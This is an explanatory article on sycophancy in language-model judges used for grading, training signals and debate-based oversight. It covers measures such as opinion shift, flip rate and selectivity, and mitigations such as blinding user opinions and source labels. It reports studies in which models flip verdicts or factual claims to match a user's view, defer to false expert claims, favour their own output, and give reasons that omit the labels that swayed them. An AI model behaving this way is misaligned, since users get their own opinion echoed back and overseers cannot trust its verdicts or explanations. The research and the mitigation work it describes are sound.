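# Reducing the influence of stated opinions on language-model judges

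## How a stated opinion can change a model judge's verdict

A model judge is a language model that reads arguments or answers and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use model judges to grade the output of other models, supply training signals, and decide which of two sides argued better. The user who asks for the verdict may mention in the prompt which side they agree with. That remark gives no reason to prefer either side, yet it can change the verdict. This is usually called sycophancy, which means shifting an answer or verdict toward a view someone has stated, without a reason that bears on the question.

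Developers have five main ways to reduce the influence of stated opinions on a judge. They can hide opinions and identities from it, fine-tune it (train it further) on examples in which opinions carry no information about the correct verdict, warn it in the prompt, alter its internal activations while it runs, or combine the verdicts of several judges. Which method is worth trying depends on why the opinion changed the verdict.

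### The judge and the debate

In the simplest setting, the judge compares two texts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) write the judge's prompt as P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂) in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, where I is an instruction, Q a question, and R₁ and R₂ the two responses. The verdict y = J(P) is the response the judge J prefers. They instruct the judge to consider six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants. In a debate, the responses are the two sides' arguments, and a user's opinion is an additional sentence in the prompt that belongs to neither side.

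Irving and colleagues introduced debate to AI safety in 2018 as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that outperforms its supervisors at the task. A person who cannot check an answer directly may still be able to follow an argument about it. So two equally capable debaters take opposite sides and attack each other's case over several rounds, then a human or a weaker model reads the transcript and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the honest side tends to win, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

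The argument breaks down if the judge votes with the user. Training would then reward whichever debater was on the user's side, and debaters could learn to claim that side first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found something similar in debaters. They gave four models 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and described to each model a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own earlier answers. When asked which side they wanted to defend, the models tended to pick the one that suited the described judge. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such outlook and had instructions to stay objective, so the experiment leaves open whether a judge would adapt to a user.

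### Three influences on a verdict

At least three things besides the arguments can push a judge toward one side. The first is the user's stated opinion. The second is information about the debaters, usually from a source label, a piece of text such as "expert" or "human" that identifies who produced an argument. *The Silent Judge* (2025), for instance, reports that judges consistently favoured responses labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's. The third is the judge's prior belief, the side it favours before it reads any argument or stated opinion.

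These are easy to confuse in practice. Suppose a user writes that they support a ban on cars in the city centre, that a transport economist argued for the ban, and that a shopkeeper argued against it. A verdict for the ban could come from the opinion, from the labels, from what the judge would have answered anyway, or from the quality of the economist's case. Only by changing one of these and holding the rest fixed can an experimenter tell them apart. The five methods also reach them unequally:

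| Method | User's stated opinion | Knowledge of the debaters | Prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding opinions and identities | Removes it from the prompt | Removes the label, though style may still give the author away | Leaves it in place |
| Fine-tuning on uninformative opinions | Trains the judge to disregard it | Only if the training data also vary the labels | Not a target |
| Warning in the prompt | Asks the judge to disregard it | Only if the warning mentions it | Can ask the judge to set its own view aside |
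| Steering activations | Pushes the judge away from agreeing with the user | Not a target, unless the direction covers it | Not a target |
| Several judges | Helps only where judges react differently | Helps only where judges react differently | Dilutes beliefs that the judges do not share |

Prior belief is the hardest of the three to address, because a model judge can have its own opinion even when the prompt doesn't include the user's. On moral questions, there is also no answer key for measuring how much that belief affected the verdict.

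### The same text, a different assessment

The early evidence comes from chat assistants giving feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, poems and arguments. GPT-3.5 wrote the arguments, 300 short passages in styles such as a news article or a research report, with instructions to hide a specified logical error in each. Each assistant commented first on the text alone, and then again after the user added that they really liked it, really disliked it, had written it, or had not written it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the first and picked the more positive one.

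Sharma and colleagues define feedback positivity as the share of comments that were more positive than the assistant's comment on the text alone. They measure sycophancy as the difference in feedback positivity between remarks implying that the user likes the text and remarks implying that they do not, averaged over the kinds of text. Assistants frequently became more positive when the user liked or had written the passage, and more negative when the user disliked it.

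In one of their examples, the argument was that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours. When the user said they disliked the argument, Claude 2 replied that it rested on a flawed premise and denied that sunlight contains a true mix of visible wavelengths. The same model told a user who liked the argument that it was strong and that the same premise was accurate. The user's remark had reversed the model's position on a matter of fact, as well as changing how polite the reply was.

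Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for an earlier training set. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though truthfulness also predicted their choices. A model trained on such comparisons learns to agree with users as well as to be truthful, and there is no obvious reason it would stop agreeing with them when it is used as a judge.

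### Newer models

The result still holds. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran the feedback task on GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-4o comparing each pair of comments in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. With no special system prompt, and leaving out ties, the comment was more positive than the neutral one in 94.7% of comparisons when the user really liked the text and in 2.2% when the user really disliked it. Authorship mattered less: 79.5% when the user had written the text, 45.6% when they had not. (A model that paid no attention to the remark would sit near 50%.)

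The comparison behind these figures records which comment was warmer but not by how much, so one extra friendly adjective counts the same as a reversal like the one about sunlight. The figures also come from chat answers, whereas a judge has to choose a side.

Two other experiments test something closer to a verdict. Naveed and Fain gave the same model 1,591 pairs of stories from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each pair telling one conflict from opposite perspectives. In 392 pairs, about 25%, the model cleared both narrators. Differences in wording between the two versions may explain some of these cases. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, kept the wording identical. They presented 200 posts from the same forum to seven models, once as some narrator's story to evaluate and once as the user's own message. Between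 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the models' critical judgments disappeared when the narrator was the user, and shifts in the other direction were rare. But the first version asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post, so a model could drop its criticism because nobody had asked for any. A judge is always asked to evaluate, so presenting a story as the user's own probably has a smaller effect on a judge's verdict.

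There is direct evidence that models are somewhat less easily swayed when they act as judges. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and showed one model the other's reasoning. They presented it either as a user's objection in the next turn of a conversation or in a single prompt that contained both answers and asked the model to choose the more accurate one. Models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a user's objection, although the argument was the same. The rate at which a model changes its answer in a chat experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would do so as a judge, and is very likely too high.

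Being able to check the work does not fully protect a judge from stated opinions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases to check whether another AI system had completed its task. They added a false sentence to the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion from the one the judge had reached without that sentence. Across four judges and five datasets, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. A hedged remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work still overturned about one in ten. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had checked the work and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the added opinion, so more evidence would not have helped.

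Some tests make the user a party to the dispute. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) have a model decide a bet between the user and another person, so that favouring one disadvantages the other. The Syco-bench benchmark includes a test of how far a model sides with the user against a friend in an argument. Both tests closely resemble a debate in which the judge knows who holds which side.

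### Opinion shift and flip rate

For debates with two sides, A and B, the most direct measure compares the same arguments under opposite opinions:

opinion shift = P(verdict for A, given that the user favours A) − P(verdict for A, given that the user favours B)

In an invented example, a judge reads 100 debates. Side A wins 52 of them when the user states no opinion, 70 when the user favours A, and 38 when the user favours B. The opinion shift is 70 − 38 = 32 points. Compared with no stated opinion, side A wins 18 more debates when the user favours A and 14 fewer when the user favours B.

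The flip rate looks at debates one at a time. It is the share of individual verdicts that change when only the stated opinion, or only the label, changes:

flip rate = (number of debates whose verdict differs between the two versions) ÷ (number of debates)

In the example, at least 32 verdicts must differ, because A's total falls from 70 to 38. More may differ, because some debates could go against the user both times, to B when the user favours A and to A when the user favours B. Each of these reversals cancels one in the expected direction. Up to 30 debates could do this while 62 followed the user both times, giving a flip rate of 92% but still a shift of 62 − 30 = 32 points. An experimenter cannot tell from the totals alone whether 32 verdicts or 92 depended on the user's opinion, and so has to keep the paired verdicts.

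Published work does not always distinguish the two quantities. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses "verdict shift rate" for the share of individual judgments that change when two labels are swapped. *The Silent Judge* uses the same term for a difference in selection rates, which is analogous to opinion shift.

The direction of the shift also matters, because some wordings make a model less likely to agree with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and tested both options of each choice. When the user said they had settled on an option, agreement that it was the better one rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the question with "right?" instead lowered agreement by 7 points on average compared with the plain question, yet the models that resisted this tag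 most strongly still went along with the settled preference. A scale that starts at "no sycophancy" therefore can't record a model leaning away from the user, and a test with one fixed wording can make a model seem free of sycophancy when another wording would still sway it.

Chance also has to come out of the figures. Judges sometimes return different verdicts on identical prompts; the per-question flip rates that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists for GPT-4o-mini run from 0% to 46%. Random changes in both directions roughly cancel in the opinion shift, but in the flip rate they add up. Lukassen and colleagues deal with this by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting:

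excess flips = (share of verdicts that change with the cue) − (share that change on plain repetition)

If 10 of the invented judge's 100 verdicts changed on repetition and 40 changed with the opinion, subtracting would leave an excess of 30 points. This correction can slightly underestimate the opinion's effect on an erratic judge, because a random change sometimes undoes one that the opinion caused. The claim that at least 32 verdicts depend on the opinion is strictly true only for a judge that always gives the same verdict when a question is repeated.

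### Selectivity

A judge that votes for A in every debate has an opinion shift of 100 − 100 = 0 and a flip rate of zero. Both scores are perfect, even though the judge ignores the arguments. A low shift alone therefore doesn't show that a judge is good, and a method that lowers the shift may only have made the judge less responsive to everything, including the arguments.

What a user wants is selectivity: ignoring an irrelevant opinion while still responding to good arguments and relevant evidence. One way to put a number on it is to run a second test beside the first. Take each debate, add a refutation or a piece of evidence that ought to reverse the verdict, and count how often the verdict does reverse. Then:

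selectivity = (share of verdicts that reverse on decisive evidence) − (flip rate under a changed opinion)

The table applies this to some invented judges. We assume that the judge from the example reverses on decisive evidence in 80 of 100 debates and has the lowest flip rate its totals allow.

| Invented judge | Opinion shift | Flip rate | Reverses on evidence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
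| Judge from the example | 32 points | 32% | 80% | 48 points |
| Always votes for A | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | about 0 | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 |
| Always votes with the user | 100 points | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| Ideal judge | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

If the first judge's flip rate were really 92%, its selectivity would drop to −12. The evidence test needs its own control, such as an irrelevant passage of equal length. Without one, a judge that changes its verdict after any new text would appear to respond to reasons.

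Existing measures apply the same idea to tasks with an answer key. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* defines "correction selectivity" as accepting correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models, which rate responses during training. It measures how often a user's wrong suggestion reverses a correct preference and how often a right suggestion corrects a mistaken one.

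A model that rarely follows a user's opinion may also rarely follow a reliable source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed a factual answer when a user suggested a different one, and how often they did so when the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27% of the time, a gap of 6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Opus 5 looks like a much better candidate for a judge if only the user's suggestions are counted, but on these questions it was less sycophantic mostly because it changed its answers less often, whoever made the suggestion. The questions were multiple-choice with a correct answer, so the same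 may not hold for verdicts on debates.

### Opinions, instructions and evidence

A judge should ignore a user's opinion about a debate, such as "I think A is right", but not the user's instructions or testimony. "Judge only whether each side answered the other's strongest objection" is an instruction the user is entitled to give, and a verdict that changes because of it is not sycophantic. "I worked at that hospital, and nobody asked the patients for consent" is testimony. It may favour one side, but it bears on the question, so the judge would be wrong to disregard it.

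Probability theory gives a way to draw the line between opinion and testimony. On a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule says:

new odds on A = old odds on A × P(statement, if A is right) ÷ P(statement, if B is right)

Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If it says the answer is A, the odds of A are multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so a judge that started at even odds should move to 80% confidence in A. If a user would voice the same opinion whichever side were right, the multiplier is 1 and the opinion should not change the judge's confidence. Shapira and colleagues use this calculation, Bayes' rule, only as an ideal, because nobody knows these probabilities in ordinary conversation. They found that models followed a claim more often when its source was described as more accurate, so models are at least somewhat sensitive to how well supported a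 claim appears. They also argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be true.

That standard makes the experiment by Brown and colleagues less clear-cut than it looks. They say their sentence about the domain expert has no bearing on the correct verdict, but the judges could not have known that, and an expert's confident review is usually evidence. However, the judges had already inspected the work themselves, which counts against them. In a related test, where the judge marked which kinds of error were present, a sentence asserting that an error was there influenced it much more than a sentence asking it to check for one. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to confine users to instructions.

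An independent verdict is more useful to the user than one that takes their opinion into account, even though people are often right and a multiplier of exactly 1 is unusual. The user already has the opinion and can weigh an independent verdict against it. If the judge factors the opinion into the verdict, the user gets part of their own view back and may mistake it for independent support, in effect counting it twice.

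The categories are hardest to tell apart in moral debates. "I care more about autonomy than welfare" could be a rubric for the judge to apply or a hint about which side should win, and it may not be clear which from the wording alone. A user who means it as a rubric can say so before the debate begins, without naming a side. An experimenter measuring opinion shift should keep the rubric and the evidence the same in both versions of the prompt and change only the side the user says they favour.

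## Hiding the user's opinion from the judge

In blinding, a person, a program or a second language model removes the user's opinion from the request before the judge reads it, so the opinion cannot influence the judge. The method doesn't require further training or access to the judge's internal workings, so it also suits commercial models that outsiders can only prompt.

### The procedure

Blinding a request takes five steps:

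1. Find every passage that reveals which side the user favours, including direct statements, leading questions and credentials that lend the opinion weight.
2. Delete those passages. If the request makes no sense without one of them, replace it with neutral wording.
3. Restate the dispute in the third person, so that "my argument" and "her argument" become the arguments of two people with arbitrary labels.
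4. Open a fresh session that contains no earlier messages and no saved information about the user.
5. Present both sides' arguments in one prompt and ask for a verdict.

In an invented example, the user is one of the two people in the dispute and writes:

> I've been a transport planner for twenty years and I'm convinced the city should ban cars from the centre. My friend disagrees, though even she accepts that buses on the ring road run every five minutes. Isn't her worry about shopkeepers overblown? Please judge only whether each of us answered the other's strongest objection.
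>
> My argument: [text]
>
> Her argument: [text]

After blinding, the judge reads:

> Two people disagree about whether the city should ban cars from the centre. Both accept that buses on the ring road run every five minutes. Judge only whether each person answered the other's strongest objection. Who did this better? Answer "D" or "Q".
>
> Person D's argument: [text, unchanged]
>
> Person Q's argument: [text, unchanged]

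The second version leaves out the user's career, their conviction and the leading question about shopkeepers. It keeps the user's instruction and the agreed fact about the buses. Running the prompt again with the arguments swapped guards against the judge preferring whichever comes first.

To check the rewriting, an evaluator can write the request twice, with the user on a different side each time, and then blind both versions, giving each argument the same label and position in both. If the blinded versions match word for word, the judge reads the same prompt in both cases, so its opinion shift must be zero apart from chance variation. Any difference between them is either a leftover cue or information that only one of the original requests contained.

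A fixed form makes prompts from users with different opinions much more likely to match. The user enters the question, the two arguments, any criteria and any agreed facts, and software places them in a standard prompt. Nobody then has to detect opinions in free text, although a user could still include one in the criteria.

### Automatic rewriting

Most requests arrive as free text, and a language model can rewrite them to remove the user's opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, instructed Llama 2 70B Chat to extract the part of a user's text that was not opinion and to separate the background from the question. The same model then answered from the extracted text alone. They tested this on 200 trivia prompts in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one. Accuracy was 62.8%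 with the opinions included, 80.3% after rewriting, and 82.0% on prompts that had never contained an opinion, so rewriting recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy.

Weston and Sukhbaatar's second test, which is closer to judging, applied the feedback task of Sharma and colleagues to arguments. GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each piece of feedback from −5 to 5, and objectivity was defined as 5 minus the absolute value of that rating. Rewriting the prompts raised average objectivity from 2.23 to 3.82. However, the original prompts without any remark from the user scored only 3.0, so the rewriting had removed more than the remark. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that it also removed some of the persuasive language from the arguments.

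That would be a fault in a judge, whose verdict should depend on what the debaters wrote. (The measure also favors bland comments, so one that rightly condemns a terrible argument scores close to zero.) Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes cut long passages short when copying them. The remedy for both problems is to send only the user's own words to the rewriting model and let ordinary software copy the arguments.

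A rewriting prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) covers more kinds of cue. It instructs a model to remove stated stances, flattery, leading language, emotionally loaded framing, and signs of status or group membership, while keeping the facts the task requires. A fresh instance of the model then answers the rewritten conversation, and comparing its answer with the original one exposes any sycophancy. Someone running a judge could likewise request a verdict on both versions. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, something the rewriting removed had influenced the judge.

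Models do not reliably blind requests on their own. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. In disputes between the user and someone else, Qwen hardly ever used the tool, and the prompts that the models did send often lacked information the copy needed. In a separate test about ignoring race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated a person's gender outright, but pronouns revealed it in 33% of the prompts sent after the model was told to ignore gender. The models had only a short description of the tool, and a detailed rewriting instruction or a newer model may well do better.

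### Blinded verdicts on two-party disputes

Christian and Mazor therefore used a template to produce the blinded prompts for their main test. Their results show the effect of correct blinding, but not how often a model would blind a request correctly.

Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about matters such as shared housing, loans and inheritance. Each had one set of facts and an account from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, under the headings "My side of the story" and "Their side of the story", and an instruction to choose a side in one word. The researchers then swapped the headings and the order of the accounts without changing the accounts themselves.

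On average, both models strongly favoured whichever account carried the user's heading, though GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. The opinion shift is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks a given party. Swapping the headings shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds by 9.34 on average and Qwen's by 16.10. A shift of 9.34 multiplies the odds by about 11,000, but a model that is already almost certain can move a long way on this scale without changing its verdict.

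The headings in the blinded prompts labeled each person with a randomly chosen letter, as in "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". Nothing in these prompts identified the user, so the user's identity could not affect the verdict.

The user's opinion can still affect the answer they receive if the blinded verdict passes through a model that has been told who is asking. Christian and Mazor gave each model the verdict of its blinded copy and let it make the final choice. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict in 83% of cases when that verdict favored the user and in 76% when it did not. Some of the bias therefore returned, though much less than with any of the instructions they tried. Showing the user the blinded verdict directly is safer.

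The original request also has to be hidden from the judge. When Weston and Sukhbaatar left it in the prompt beside the rewritten version, accuracy on the trivia questions was 74.5% instead of 80.3%. In their race and gender test, Christian and Mazor put a redacted scenario in the same conversation as the original and asked the model to consider only the redacted one. GPT-4.1's answers were further from its truly blinded answers (7.25 on the log-odds scale) than when it answered the original (3.85).

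### One argument, two presentations

Kim and Khashabi compared chat objections with side-by-side judging and showed how much the presentation matters. They tested eight models on 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, LogiQA, MedMCQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Among the questions on which a model and a rival disagreed, they aimed for the model to be right on half and the rival on the other half.

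Each model saw the rival's full reasoning either in a follow-up message from the user or in a single judging prompt that listed the two answers as first and second response. The table shows the share of cases in which each model adopted the rival answer.

| Model | As a follow-up | When judging | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | −4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | −9.7 |
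| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | −6.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | −8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | −29.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | −24.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | −24.5 |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | −12.5 |

The three Llama models account for much of the average drop. Across the other five, adoption fell only from about 44% to 40%, and the falls for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini were not statistically significant. Adoption rose significantly for GPT-4o-mini, so side-by-side presentation does not make every model harder to sway.

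Adopting the rival answer is a mistake only when the rival is wrong. Kim and Khashabi therefore also report a net correction rate:

net correction = (share of wrong answers that the model corrected) − (share of right answers that it abandoned)

Net correction was 21.1 points for follow-ups and 24.6 points for judging. Averaged over the eight models, judging reduced the adoption of wrong rival answers from 45% to 31%, but it also reduced the adoption of right ones from 66% to 56%. Most of the difference was that models kept the original answer more often when judging, whether or not it was correct. When half the original answers are right, the 3.5-point gain in net correction adds less than two percentage points to final accuracy.

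The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing an opinion, because the two prompts differed in several ways. In the follow-up prompt, the rival argument came from the user, after the model's own answer. In the judging prompt, it came from an unnamed source and appeared beside the model's answer. The follow-up prompt also asked only for a letter, whereas the judging prompt asked the model to analyse both lines of reasoning first, which might improve the answer by itself. Neither prompt contained a phrase such as "I think", so there was no explicit statement of opinion to remove.

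Kim and Khashabi's other follow-ups suggest that such phrasing matters a lot. When the user gave only the rival answer, in the neutral format of an assessment task, models adopted it 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", again without reasons, they adopted it 84.5% of the time. The neutral message also reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis, so the wording of the claim may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test for judges would use the side-by-side prompt throughout and vary only whether it includes a sentence such as "I think the second response is right".

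### The opinion or the expertise

Users often support an opinion with a credential, as the transport planner did. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested whether the opinion or the credential influences the model. They gave seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. In one condition, the question stood alone. In another, the user added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a randomly chosen wrong option. In three more, the user also claimed to be a beginner, to have intermediate knowledge or to be an expert. The remaining conditions attributed the belief and the expertise to someone else ("they believe").

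With the bare opinion, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. A model that guessed at random would agree 25% of the time. Averaging the seven models' results in the other conditions gives:

| Who holds the opinion | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ("I believe") | 62.8% | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Someone else ("they believe") | 43.5% | 46.2% | 48.1% |

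Claimed expertise made almost no difference when the user spoke in the first person. Six of the models varied by less than 5 points across the three levels of claimed expertise, and Pythia 6.9B varied by about 7. Deleting the credential but leaving the opinion would have achieved very little.

Attributing the opinion to a third person reduced its influence but left a lot of it, and here the person's credentials did affect some models. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the opinion 23.9% of the time when it was attributed to a beginner and 35.3% of the time when it was attributed to an expert. A rewriting model that turns "I'm a professor and I believe the ban is right" into "a professor believes the ban is right" therefore removes only part of the opinion's influence. The rewrite can describe the dispute in the third person, but it should leave out the opinion.

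Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When an opinion specified the preferred answer, the same heads carried that opinion however the user phrased it. Rewording such an opinion may therefore weaken the signal without removing it.

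The finding about credentials probably does not extend to current judges. The models that Wang and colleagues tested were small, and some, such as Pythia, had not been trained to follow instructions. In experiments by Brown and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, newer models gave more weight to sources that seemed more reliable. It is safer to delete both the opinion and the credential, unless the credential is itself evidence in the dispute.

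### Opinions that survive rewriting

Some requests reveal the user's side without stating an opinion. "Isn't her worry overblown?" is grammatically a question, so a filter that looks for "I think" or "I believe" would miss it. *SWAY* (2026) tested assumptions that users express through declaratives, commands and negative questions, and found effects that varied with the grammatical form and the model. A leftover cue can even reduce agreement with the user, as "right?" did in Parikh's experiment, so it isn't safe to correct for such cues by assuming that they favour the user's side.

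Developers can test a rewriting model on requests whose slant they know. *SyPS* (2026) provides templates for this, including a neutral one that asks whether a person in a described situation is in the wrong. Other versions add that the user is completely sure they did nothing wrong, or that they may have been at fault. After blinding, all of them should look like the neutral request. The hedged versions are the most important for testing the detection step, because a user who admits to doubt still reveals which way they lean.

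The choice of question is harder to neutralise. The question "Which of her claims about shopkeepers are unsupported?" may be neutrally worded, but it directs the judge to look for faults on only one side. A rewriting model that preserves the task will also preserve this slant. The operator can avoid it by asking a standard question in every debate, such as which side better answered the other's objections, and treating a request to examine one side as a separate task. However, a standard question doesn't settle which considerations should count, which people often disagree about in moral disputes.

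Some chat services save details about a user and add them to later conversations, so the user's opinions can reach the judge even when the request omits them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that context from a user's interactions often makes models more sycophantic, and it distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, the model is too ready to agree with the user. In perspective sycophancy, it adopts the user's general outlook, possibly without endorsing any particular claim. A judge that adopted a user's political outlook could weigh the arguments as that user would, even if the request were neutral. Turning off saved memory prevents this, as does calling the model through an API with only the blinded prompt.

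The most difficult passages contain both an opinion and a relevant fact. A shopkeeper might write, "I'm against the ban, because deliveries to my shop took twice as long during the trial." Deleting the sentence would discard evidence, but keeping it would reveal the user's side. The rewriting model can instead reduce it to "During the trial, deliveries to one shop took twice as long." In the trivia experiment, users gave no reasons, so there was nothing to keep except the suggested answer. When that answer was correct, the original prompts produced more correct answers than prompts without an opinion, and rewriting lost that advantage.

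Even in that form, the fact helps one side, and the user may have left out facts that help the other. If the debate has not started, the operator can give the fact to both debaters instead of to the judge. Each debater can then use it, dispute it or explain why it matters less than it seems, and the judge sees it as part of their arguments.

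## Hiding who argued each side

A request that reveals nothing about the user can still include who wrote each argument. In the debate about banning cars, "a transport economist" and "a shopkeeper" are source labels, and an operator can delete them as they would the user's opinion. The effect of deleting them depends on how strongly labels influence the judge and how much the judge can infer about the writers without them.

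### How far labels move a verdict

An experimenter can test a label's influence by keeping two responses in a fixed order, labeling each one, and then swapping the labels. *The Silent Judge* did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. A sentence after the responses stated where each supposedly came from, for example "Response 1 was written by a human author". The researchers assigned these labels regardless of who had written the text.

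On the ELI5 answers, GPT-4o chose the first response 62% of the time when that response had the expert label and the other was labeled as coming from an "unknown source". With the labels swapped, it chose the same response 44% of the time, a difference of 18 points. Swapping the human and unknown labels made a difference of 7 points, and swapping the human and language-model labels made a difference of 4. On the stories, the human label had a 16-point advantage over the language-model label with GPT-4o and a 22-point advantage with Gemini.

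The resulting order is expert, human, language model, unknown, but some parts of it are less certain than others. The researchers tried the expert label only with GPT-4o on ELI5. The human labels use the words "was written", while the unknown label uses "was generated", which suggests a machine wrote the text. In a set of 100 pairs, a difference of 4 points may come from only four verdicts.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity, and for the date of the text. The table gives results for two of the label pairs on the LitBench stories. Shifts are in percentage points toward the label named first, and the other columns show how often the judge's stated reason mentioned the label.

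| Judge | Human over language model | Reason mentions it | Educated over uneducated | Reason mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

These figures are differences in how often the judge chose the first story, although the paper defines its measure differently, so the flip rates could be higher. Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 23 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the factual answers. Labels may have more influence where quality is harder to assess, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

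Replacing model judges with people wouldn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) reports that human and model judges both trusted identical content more when its label named a human author. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues bias people's judgments about fallacies more than they bias those of language models.

### Why the judge's reasons are not enough

Reading the judge's reasons may not reveal this bias, even to an operator who searches them for appeals to expertise. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the reasons mentioned a label. The judges explained their verdicts by the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text, including when changing the labels had changed the verdict.

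A judge can also mention a label often without its verdicts shifting much overall. On the ELI5 answers in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, and Gemma 3 27B did so in 25%, but their verdicts shifted by −3 points and zero, respectively. Flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out, so the label might still have affected some verdicts. But an operator who judged bias by how often a label was mentioned would have worried about ethnicity and missed the much larger effect of a human label.

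In both experiments, the judge had to write its verdict before its reason. A language model writes its output in order, so the reason could not have contributed to the verdict. Asking for the reason first would help only if it included everything that influenced the model. *The Silent Judge* cites earlier work in which a cue suggested an answer and the models' step-by-step reasoning led to that answer without including the cue.

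A label-swap test checks whether labels affect a judge's verdicts without relying on the judge's description of its own behavior. The operator requests verdicts on the same arguments with the original labels, with the labels swapped, and with no labels, and corrects for random variation. The run without labels also shows whether one label helped its side or the other hurt its side.

### Telling a judge that a text is its own

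Developers sometimes use the same model as debater and judge, and the judge may then favour its own text, a bias called self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a model that gives its own text a high score may have written the better text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Because every sentence came from the same list, the selections did not reflect any model's prose style.

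The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges rated its selections highly too. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. They found an average self-preference of 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores, and 0.18 points when they included them. Judges differed widely, so a particular judge may still favour or penalise its own selections.

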